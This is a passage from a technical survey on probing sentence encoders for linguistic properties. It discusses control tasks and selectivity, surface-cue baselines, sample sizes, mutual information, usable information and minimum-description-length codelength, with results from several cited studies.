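The TreeDepth gain is less impressive when compared with the other two columns. The multilayer probe also adds 4.8 points for averaged word vectors and 3.1 for the untrained network, neither of which was trained to process sentences. Much of the gain may therefore come from the probe combining simple cues. The largest gain in the table, 11.8 points, is for predicting sentence length from averaged vectors, a task that doesn't require nuanced knowledge. On SOMO and CoordInv, by contrast, the multilayer probe hardly helps the untrained network, so its gains of 3.3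 and 3.6 points for the translation encoder must depend on something that changed in training.

The choice of probe can reverse a conclusion about training. With the linear probe, training on translation appears to lower SOMO accuracy by 3.1 points and Tense accuracy by 0.9. With the multilayer probe, SOMO accuracy is unchanged and Tense accuracy rises by 0.3. The same could happen with fine-tuning. If accuracy drops for a linear probe but not for a multilayer one, the property has become harder to decode linearly, but the encoder has not necessarily lost it.

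### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They train it a second time on the same vectors but with random labels, and call this a control task. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe predicts a word's tag, such as *adverb* or *plural noun*, from its vector. They used the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus with 45 tags, and vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT.

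1. List all the word types in the corpus, that is, all the distinct words.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, with the same probabilities as in the real data. "Run" might get *adverb*, and "the" might get *plural noun*.
3. Replace the true tag of every occurrence with the random tag of its type, in both the training and the test data. "Run" is now always an *adverb*, whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb.
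4. Train a new probe with the same form and settings on these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test data.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No grammatical rule predicts the random tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise that word's tag. It can do this only for words that occur in the training data, which limits control accuracy to the share of test words seen in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

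The table gives results in per cent. The default multilayer probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Dropout, a common form of regularisation, randomly switches off inputs or units during training. A linear probe of "size 10" computes the scores for all 45 tags from only ten weighted sums of the vector.

| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
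| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Size 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Multilayer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two default probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the multilayer probe is 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore not evidence that ELMo stores some part-of-speech information non-linearly. The linear probe does nearly as well with much less capacity, so most of the information must be easy to read, and the multilayer probe's low selectivity doesn't mean that it got its 97.3% by memorising.

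Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it did not make the multilayer probe more selective. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made it more selective and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the usual probes, with hundreds of hidden units, are needlessly large.

They also reduced the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and 400. For tagging, this improved selectivity without much loss of accuracy, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. But part of the improvement occurs because, with fewer training sentences, more of the test words are new to the probe, so it can't have memorised tags for them.

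The results were less clear on a harder task, in which the probe predicts which other word in the sentence each word depends on. In the control task, each word type always pointed to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Training on fewer sentences considerably reduced real accuracy. A penalty on large weights worked better, raising the multilayer probe's selectivity to 6.2 points while its accuracy fell to 90.5%. Multilayer probes were still the most accurate after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. One with two hidden layers scored 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They took this to suggest that a bilinear function can't extract all of ELMo's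 information about syntax, and accepted that a multilayer probe is sometimes the right choice.

The probes' mistakes suggest how extra capacity can distort a result. The multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that it detected "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and combined them. If so, the probe constructed a category that ELMo's vectors did not contain in that form.

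### Comparing encoders by selectivity

When the same probe is used on different vectors, selectivity and accuracy can lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Each control accuracy below is the linear probe's reported accuracy minus its reported selectivity.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
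|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 predicts parts of speech less accurately than one on layer 1, and barely better than one on the untrained network. But the control results show that words are also harder to identify from layer 2. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probe does better because it can use this clue more easily, not because layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

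The same thing can happen in a fine-tuning study. If A and C are the real and control accuracies before fine-tuning, and A′ and C′ are those after it, then

change in selectivity = (A′ − A) − (C′ − C).

Between ELMo's layers, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the linguistic task and by 6.0 points on the control task, so selectivity rises by 5.4 points. Researchers should report both changes in accuracy, because the change in selectivity alone doesn't show which accuracy moved. An encoder that made words harder to identify would become more selective even if its handling of grammar stayed the same.

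*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the vectors can't contain the answers to a random control task, so that all of the control accuracy must come from the probe. It tested a method in which the language model itself produces the tag in response to a prompt. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, and was the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper indicated the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's results, control accuracy for one type of probe ranges from 65.2% to 75.7% depending on the vectors, which should not happen if it came only from the probe. Control accuracy therefore measures both the probe's capacity and how easily word identity can be read from the vectors.

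*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the preference for simple probes on information-theoretic grounds. It also objects that control tasks are unlike natural language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. Real tagging requires attention to context, so a probe's success on one task doesn't reliably show how it solves the other.

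Selectivity is negative when a probe does better on the control task than on the real one. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes at 19 points during the pre-training of two Pythia language models. One of their tasks had labels based on a word's distance from the word it depends on, and another had labels based on its depth, the number of such links between it and the root of the sentence. Selectivity on both tasks was negative at every point. A linear probe can easily identify a word and recall its random label, whereas distance and depth depend on the rest of the sentence.

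Negative selectivity means that the real task is harder than the control for this probe, so the vectors may still contain information about depth. Selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training. The control scores changed very little, so almost all of the rise came from scores on the real tasks. When the control score is this stable, selectivity and ordinary accuracy lead to the same conclusion about change.

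Selectivity can also be too high. For tasks about short word sequences, Wang and colleagues used different sequences for training and testing, so the probe could not have memorised the random values it had to predict in the control test. They scored these tasks by R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The control R² was always negative, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real task's score, sometimes above 1.

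### Why random word labels do not suit whole sentences

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang in building a control task for a tagging dataset by giving each distinct word one random tag. This works because the same words occur in the training and test sets, so a probe that memorises a word's tag can label it correctly in the test data. Whole sentences rarely recur. If a researcher gives every sentence in a two-class SentEval task a random label, the test labels are unpredictable and every probe scores about 50%, whatever its capacity, so selectivity is simply accuracy minus 50 percentage points.

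Accuracy on the random training labels does depend on capacity. For a linear probe with two classes, fitted by least squares, it is approximately

Φ(√(p / (1 − p))),

where p is the number of weights divided by the number of training sentences, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 769 weights, the probe fits about 79% of 2,000 random labels, 61% of 10,000 and 54% of 100,000. A linear probe on BERT-base vectors therefore can't come close to memorising a full SentEval training set, although a large multilayer probe might.

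But even a probe that memorised all 100,000 sentences would do no better on new ones. In sentence tasks, the greater danger is that the probe learns a rule that carries over to new sentences, such as "many past-tense verbs mean a past-tense main clause". Giving each sentence a random label can't reveal such a rule. Several other controls are possible, and each tests something different.

One option is to tie the random label to a part of the sentence that recurs across the training and test sentences. Wang and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, where the probe reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the verb that comes next is singular or plural. In the control, the label depends only on the last token before the verb. Tying the label to the main verb would not work for SentEval's Tense task, because its designers used different main verbs in the training and test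 sentences.

A researcher could build a similar control from the WC data by assigning its 1,000 target words at random to two groups and labelling each sentence with its word's group. A high score would show that the probe can memorise arbitrary facts about words from a pooled vector. It would be better to report this score separately than to subtract it from the real task's score, because the two tasks would use different sentences and encoders vary greatly in how easily a probe can recover words from their vectors.

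A second option is to shuffle the labels, as Mendi and Bent did to measure their floor. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used this control with multilayer probes on six language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one of the twelve tasks, the probe predicts the colour of an object named in the input. An answer counted as correct if the right word was among the probe's ten highest-scoring words. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.824 with the real labels and 0.882 with the shuffled ones. The control score was at least 0.88 on all six models and always higher than the score with real labels.

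The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists the common ones for every object will nearly always include the right one. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05 before counting a property as decodable, which prevented six false positives. When the task was to predict a word's first letter, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.912 with real labels and 0.346 with shuffled ones, so the high score did reflect the input.

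Nadaf goes further and concludes that no decoder in the study could recover object colour from the models. The colour scores don't support this. Each probe gets ten guesses at about eight possible colours, so even a probe that always ranked the right colour first could hardly beat the control. The test set also has only 17 objects, a fifth of the 85, so the gap between 0.824 and 0.882 is a single object. Scoring only the probe's first choice would have been a fairer test of whether the vectors contain information about colour.

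This control also measures something different from Hewitt and Liang's. Nadaf's test objects did not occur in training, so memorised labels could not help with them, and the shuffled score reflects only how common each answer is.

A third approach is to make memorising useless. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, for example how many times "p" occurs in "apple". No test word occurred in training, and they argue that this makes a control task unnecessary. They are right about memorising, because a probe couldn't predict random counts for unseen words and would score near chance on a control task.

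Separating the words does not rule out other shortcuts. Unseen words can share endings with training words, and long words have more room for three copies of a letter. Datta and colleagues balanced the number of words for each count, but that does not remove length as a cue, as with entity counts in sentences.

### Surface cues as a stronger control

A classifier trained on the real labels but given only simple features, such as the sentence length or the words, measures directly how well these shortcuts work. This baseline can be hard to beat. In Wang and colleagues' agreement task, always answering "plural" is right 66.9% of the time, but a classifier that looks only at the last token before the verb, and gives the answer most common for that token in training, is right 84.7% of the time.

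The way the sentences were selected probably explains this. All of them have between one and four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". These nouns differ from the subject in number, so if the last token is one of them and is singular, the verb is plural. A probe with 80% accuracy would beat the majority baseline by 13 points but be less accurate than a lookup table that doesn't use the subject.

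For the SentEval tasks, Conneau and colleagues' length-only and word-count classifiers serve the same purpose. The translation encoder scores 89.5% on Tense, which is 39.5 points above the majority baseline but only 11.8 above the word-count classifier. The smaller gap is the better starting point for claims about what the encoder adds. It does not measure probe capacity, however, so a researcher who uses a multilayer probe needs to compare it with both the surface-cue classifier and a linear probe.

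### Training-set size and the ranking of encoders

Researchers often use probes to rank encoders, but the ranking may depend on the type of probe and the amount of training data. Eger and colleagues tested this with seven encoders and nine English tasks. They combined four classifiers with training sets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences. The classifiers were logistic regression, a multilayer probe, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) and Naive Bayes (which treats the numbers in the vector as independent evidence). The test set always had 10,000 sentences.

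They first kept the classifier fixed and correlated the encoders' scores at one training size with their scores at another. Averaged over tasks and pairs of sizes, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for every classifier except Naive Bayes, for which it was 0.63. For the least similar pair of sizes, it fell to about 0.5, and to 0.17 for Naive Bayes. Results at 10,000 and 20,000 sentences agreed best with those at other sizes. Results at the smallest size, 2,000, and at SentEval's default of 100,000 agreed least.

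Comparing classifiers gave similar results. Logistic regression and the multilayer probe had the highest average correlation, at 0.79. Both correlated moderately with the random forest, at about 0.64, and weakly with Naive Bayes, at 0.20 and 0.24.

For each task, Eger and colleagues looked for the ranking of encoders with the most support across all 24 combinations. They then scored each combination by how closely its rankings matched these, counting only correlations of at least 0.75. With nine tasks, the highest possible score is 9.

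| Classifier | Training sentences | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10,000 | 7.6 |
| Logistic regression | 20,000 | 7.3 |
| Random forest | 100,000 | 7.2 |
| Multilayer | 20,000 | 7.0 |
| Multilayer | 30,000 | 7.0 |
| Multilayer | 10,000 | 6.9 |

Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences is the most stable, though only narrowly. A tenth of SentEval's default size appears to be enough, which helps anyone who has to label sentences by hand or work in a language with few resources.

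Results from 100,000 sentences are not necessarily less accurate. The two least stable sizes are the smallest and largest tested. A size in the middle has close neighbours on both sides, so it will tend to agree with more of the others even if results simply change gradually as the data grow. The gap between 30,000 and 100,000 is also large. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking the stable region for a "region of truth". More data is still preferable for finding the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, because a small training set puts encoders with long vectors at a disadvantage by giving the probe more weights to estimate from the same number of sentences.

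It is safest to train the probe on sets of several sizes and plot the results. If the fine-tuned encoder scores lower than the original at 2,000 sentences but equally well at 100,000, the probe can still recover the property but needs more examples. If the gap is the same at every size, a shortage of training data probably doesn't explain it.

### How many examples a comparison needs

A difference between two scores may also be due to chance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how many sentences it takes to tell two probing results apart, using four SentEval tasks. They judged each comparison with McNemar's test, which applies when two probes classify the same test sentences. If b is the number of sentences that only the first probe gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right, the test computes

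χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

The test ignores sentences that both probes get right or both get wrong. The difference between the probes is usually considered significant if χ² is above 3.84. Zhu and colleagues required a power of at least 0.8, so the test should detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. They estimated power by drawing many samples from the test data and counting how often the result was significant.

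| Task | Comparison | Approximate gap in points | Test sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BShift | BERT, before and after training on scrambled text | 13 | 256 |
| Tense | BERT and averaged word vectors | 3 | 4,096 |
| SentLen | Linear and multilayer probe on BERT | 3 | 3,072 |
| BShift | Linear and multilayer probe on BERT | 1 | more than 16,384 |

Each training-set size was four times the one before it, so the true requirement could be well below the number in the table. For Tense, for example, 1,024 sentences were too few and 4,096 were enough. The training sets were always four times as large as the test sets.

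In the first row, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 200 steps on text with its tokens in random order. This damaged its sensitivity to word order so badly that a few hundred sentences were enough to detect the change. In the last row, they could not detect a difference between the two probes even with their largest test set, and concluded that there may be none. Their multilayer probe had only 20 hidden units, so a larger one might still do better.

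They also proposed a formula for estimating the required training size from a small pilot study. It starts from a standard bound on how far a trained classifier's accuracy can be from the best possible, and asks for enough data to make this smaller than half the observed gap. For BERT-base vectors, their recommendations amount to about

N = 384 / gap²,

or roughly 154,000 training sentences for a gap of 5 points (0.05) and 3.8 million for a gap of 1 point.

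This formula is less reliable than the experiments. Its bound depends on the number of possible classifiers, which Zhu and colleagues give as 2³² × (D + 1) for a vector of D numbers. But if each of D + 1 weights can take 2³² values, there are 2³² raised to the power D + 1 combinations, and the corrected bound would be far too loose to be useful. The recommendations also vary greatly with the pilot study. They ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million for the Tense comparison, because one pilot happened to find a gap of only 0.9 points. In practice, 16,384 training sentences were enough.

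For a before-and-after comparison, McNemar's test itself leads to a simpler estimate. If d is the share of test sentences that exactly one of the two probes gets right, the number of test sentences needed for a power of 0.8 is about

M = 7.85 × d / gap².

If the probes before and after fine-tuning differ in this way on 10% of the sentences, detecting a 1-point gap requires about 7,850 test sentences, so SentEval's 10,000 are enough. If they differ on 20%, it requires about 15,700, which is more than SentEval has. Detecting a change of 4.7 points, like the one Mosbach and colleagues found on the swapped-words task, requires only about 710 sentences even at 20%.

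This calculation treats the two trained probes as fixed. A different random seed or sample of training sentences could produce slightly different probes, and fine-tuning the encoder again could change the vectors. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained each probe with several random seeds and pooled the results. For fine-tuned encoders, a researcher would also need to repeat the fine-tuning, because even a highly significant McNemar result from one run might apply only to that copy of the encoder.

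## What information theory says about "encoded"

Whether fine-tuning has removed tense from an encoder depends on how we define "encode". Information theory has an exact definition, but by that definition fine-tuning hardly ever removes anything. Researchers therefore measure how easily a probe can extract a property to describe what fine-tuning changes.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

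Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone has looked at the sentence or its vector. For a label T that takes the value t with probability p(t), it is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a balanced two-class task such as Tense. In the set of 10,000 sentences labelled by their number of entities, the five classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.07 and 0.055, so

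H(T) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.269 + 0.230 = 1.87 bits.

With equal classes, the entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the vector R is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Mutual information can't exceed H(T), so the two versions of the entity task have different ceilings. Suppose again that the vectors record only whether a sentence has any entities. In the natural data, half the sentences have none, which leaves no uncertainty about T, and the other half leave 1.75 bits each. The average uncertainty left is 0.87 bits, and the mutual information is 1 bit. In the balanced data, four fifths of the sentences leave 2 bits each, and the mutual information is 0.72 bits. The same vectors reach 53% of the ceiling in the natural data and 31% in the balanced data.

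Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate H(T | R) with a probe that gives each label a probability. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over test sentences, where q is the probability it gave to the correct label. The expected cross-entropy equals H(T | R) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. KL divergence is never negative, so H(T) minus the expected cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information.

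The bound can be loose even for an accurate probe. In the natural entity data, an ideal probe has a cross-entropy of 0.87 bits. Another probe might assign 97% probability to "one" and 1% to each higher count whenever a sentence has entities. Like the ideal probe, it would be right 75% of the time, but its overconfidence would raise the cross-entropy to 1.67 bits and lower the estimate from 1 bit to 0.20, even though the encoded information is the same.

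### The argument that encoding loses nothing

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* treats mutual information as the natural definition of how much a vector encodes about a label.

The vector is a function of the sentence. Applying a function to data can't add information about anything else, a result called the data-processing inequality. For an encoder f and a sentence S,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S),

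so the vector holds no more about tense than the sentence does.

No two sentences share a vector, so one could in principle look up a sentence from its vector. The sentence is therefore a function of the vector, just as the vector is a function of the sentence. The data processing inequality then holds in both directions, so the vector contains exactly as much information about tense as the sentence does.

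Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the vector and the linguistic property, so the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, whatever its size. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the vector encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. On this view, that is a false dichotomy, because a probe estimates the information by learning the task.

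The paper accepts that, under this definition, looking for syntax in an encoder's vectors is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. For most SentEval tasks, we can work out the answer without a probe. A parser assigned the Tense labels by a fixed rule, so the sentence determines the label, and any encoder that keeps sentences distinct, even one with random weights, holds the full 1 bit. In BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, the sentence doesn't fully determine the label, because some altered sentences could pass for originals, but all such encoders still hold the same amount of information about it.

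For an encoder f and its fine-tuned version f′, it follows that

I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S) = I(T; f′(S))

as long as both keep sentences distinct. The drop that Mosbach and colleagues found on the swapped-words task after fine-tuning on film reviews therefore need not mean that any information about word order disappeared. Premise 4, which equates a change in accuracy with a change in what the vectors carry, is then false if "carry" means mutual information.

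### Do encoders keep sentences distinct?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues by counting that different sentences get different vectors. There are uncountably many possible vectors but only countably many sentences, so two sentences are about as likely to share a vector as two random draws are to match. But encoders do not draw vectors at random. The average of fixed word vectors also lies in a continuous space, yet it is identical for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Averaging loses word order, and Conneau and colleagues' probes on averaged vectors hardly beat chance on BShift. First-token pooling at BERT's input layer loses even more, because the first token's vector there is the same for every sentence.

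*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that text-generating decoder-only transformers, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, give different prompts different last-token vectors with probability 1. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of producing a collision. A step of gradient descent can't squeeze a region of possible weights into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training and fine-tuning.

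Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical vectors in any of six models. They conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". In Sion's *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe on a language model's hidden states scored 0.020 at identifying a path that the model had not chosen in a small symbolic environment. A baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. The hidden states are computed from that text, and Sion does not treat the probe's failure as evidence that they lack the information.

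The proof doesn't cover mean pooling or BERT, in which each token's vector depends on the words both before and after it. A similar argument might work for both, but someone would have to find weights that give different vectors for every pair of sentences. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) found no identical mean-pooled vectors in a sample of DNA sequences, but notes that a sample can't rule them out for all sequences.

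Vectors can also be distinct but very close. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) propose a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar averages but their token vectors are spread out differently. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT's mean score was 0.396. Three encoders made from BERT by contrastive fine-tuning, which teaches an encoder to place related texts close together and others further apart, scored between 0.018 and 0.193. For one encoder made from a smaller model, MiniLM, the score instead rose from 0.242 to 0.313. Hara and colleagues attribute the low scores to token vectors becoming more alike within each text, so averaging discards less. Fine-tuning can therefore change how much detail averaging blurs, even if it never gives two sentences identical vectors.

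Finite precision is a smaller problem than it may seem. A vector of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits, while 28 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 need at most about 416. Rounding can still merge two vectors that differ very slightly. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Von Strauss also warns that the guarantee about training may fail with gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common.

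Finite data matters most when probes are used to estimate how much information a representation holds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* trained 50 multilayer probes per language to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT and 50 more from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, then kept the best of each. If BERT's vectors are unique, they identify the word, so they must hold at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. Yet BERT's probe had the lower cross-entropy in only five of eleven languages. In English it reached 0.23 bits against fastText's 0.39, but in Turkish it reached 0.36 against 0.23, an estimated gain of −0.13 bits when the true gain can't be negative.

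*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) expresses the error in such a gain as the difference between the two probes' KL penalties. The Turkish BERT probe must therefore have been at least 0.13 bits further from the ideal than the fastText probe. For the same task before and after fine-tuning,

estimated change = true change − (KL′ − KL),

where KL and KL′ are the penalties before and after. If the true change is zero, the whole measured change reflects how well the probes fit. A drop then still means something: the property has become harder for this kind of probe to learn from this much data.

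*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) attributes the counterintuitive results to the definition of mutual information. The definition assumes the true distribution is known, so by this measure training examples add no information and processing a sentence never helps. But a probe that has to learn from examples can benefit from both. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* itself ends by recommending that researchers find a rigorous way to measure how easily information can be extracted.

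### Information that a limited probe can use

One such measure restricts which predictors are allowed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with encrypted messages. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted messages have the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. A real reader, with limited computation, can predict much more about those plans after the messages are decrypted.

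They fix a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach with the vector, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. Usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class, computation can increase it.

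In the earlier example, the verb is in the past tense when exactly one of two numbers in the vector is 1. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, the mutual information between the vector and tense is 1 bit. The best a logistic regression can do is assign each tense a probability of 50% for every vector, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. If fine-tuning adds a third number, the product of the other two, a linear probe can separate the tenses perfectly and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such features as making existing information more usable without creating any.

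Fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower usable information while mutual information stays the same, so anyone claiming that a property is *retained* has to name the probe, the pooling rule and the layer. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the probe family V and typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. Usable information is therefore easier to estimate for linear probes than for large multilayer ones.

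*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which adopts the measure, warns that the value for one example can be negative if the predictor would have done better without the input. Averaging the values over part of the data doesn't give the usable information for that part, because the predictor was fitted to a different mix of examples. So to measure how much information a linear probe can use in long sentences, a researcher has to train a probe on long sentences.

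### Codelength

V-information assumes that the best probe in the class has already been found, and ignores how many examples it took to find it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take that number into account. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which it gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. The codelength is the total number of bits for all labels, including any needed for Bob to obtain the probe.

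In the online version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first t₁ labels at a fixed cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the result to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(y | r),

where the sum runs over all labels y after the first t₁, r is the vector that goes with y, and pᵢ is the latest probe when Alice sends y. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far, until the last one completes the dataset.

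The table works through an invented example with 1,600 Tense labels and five blocks.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label, before fine-tuning | Total | Bits per label, after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.40 | 160 | 0.65 | 260 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.35 | 280 | 0.40 | 320 |
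| 1,600 | | | 710 | | 945 |

Sending every label at the fixed rate would take 1,600 bits. Compression, the ratio of that number to the codelength, falls from 2.25 to 1.69 after fine-tuning. If a probe trained on all 1,600 labels needs 0.35 bits per label with either encoder, an ordinary comparison at full training size would find no difference. The labels would take 560 bits with either encoder. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the codelength as the number of bits needed to describe the probe, here 150 before fine-tuning and 385 after.

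Codelength depends on the size of the dataset. With SentEval's 100,000 training sentences, half of the labels are in the last block, and the first 3,200 add only about 3,200 bits even if the early probes learn nothing. Codelength then mostly reflects how well a probe does with plenty of data, so codelengths are comparable only when they are computed on the same number of sentences with the same blocks. Zhu and colleagues derive an error bound for the online code that is looser than the one for accuracy by a factor proportional to n/t₁, where n is the total number of labels and t₁ is the number in the first block. With Voita and Titov's blocks, that ratio is 1,000.

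Their other version, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution over the weights, and Alice needs more bits the further the trained result is from that prior. A weight that can be imprecise without harming the predictions takes few bits. The online code needs no such prior, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends it for analysing fine-tuning because it's unclear how a neural network's parameter count relates to its effective complexity.

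### Codelength compared with accuracy

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, using real part-of-speech tags and a control task that assigns each word a random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
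|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take about 1.7 times as many bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

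They call accuracy "wrong" in those eight settings, which is too harsh. A layer 0 vector identifies the word but not its context. That is enough to determine a random tag, whereas many real tags depend on the rest of the sentence, so we should expect higher final accuracy on random tags there. The codes for random tags are longer because one word's random tag doesn't help predict another's, so the probe has to learn each word separately. Accuracy and codelength measure different things, and codelength is the better guide to whether the vectors are organised by part of speech.

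Codelength also separated layers 1 and 2 more reliably than accuracy did. Layer 1 was more accurate with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% to 97.38%), but the layers' codelengths differed clearly with both seeds. The variational code, which removes unnecessary units, left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for real tags at layer 1, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

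In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose weights above the word vectors were random. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, and the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long. The gap in accuracy looks smaller than the gap in code length partly because of the scale, since the error rate also nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. On phrase labels, where accuracy is further from its ceiling, the trained network is clearly better on both measures, with 86.4% accuracy against 77.6% and a code length of 570,000 bits against 1,081,000.

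*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code beyond language, to probe the time-series model Chronos. It updates a single probe on new and replayed data instead of retraining it for every block. By its standard, a selective probe should compress the real labels but not the control labels. None of the probes in the table would meet this standard, because they compress even the random tags by a factor of 7 to 17 relative to a fixed-rate code. The standard makes sense only when the control labels have no regularity that a probe could learn, and the random tags do have one, since each word always gets the same tag.

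### Accuracy against complexity

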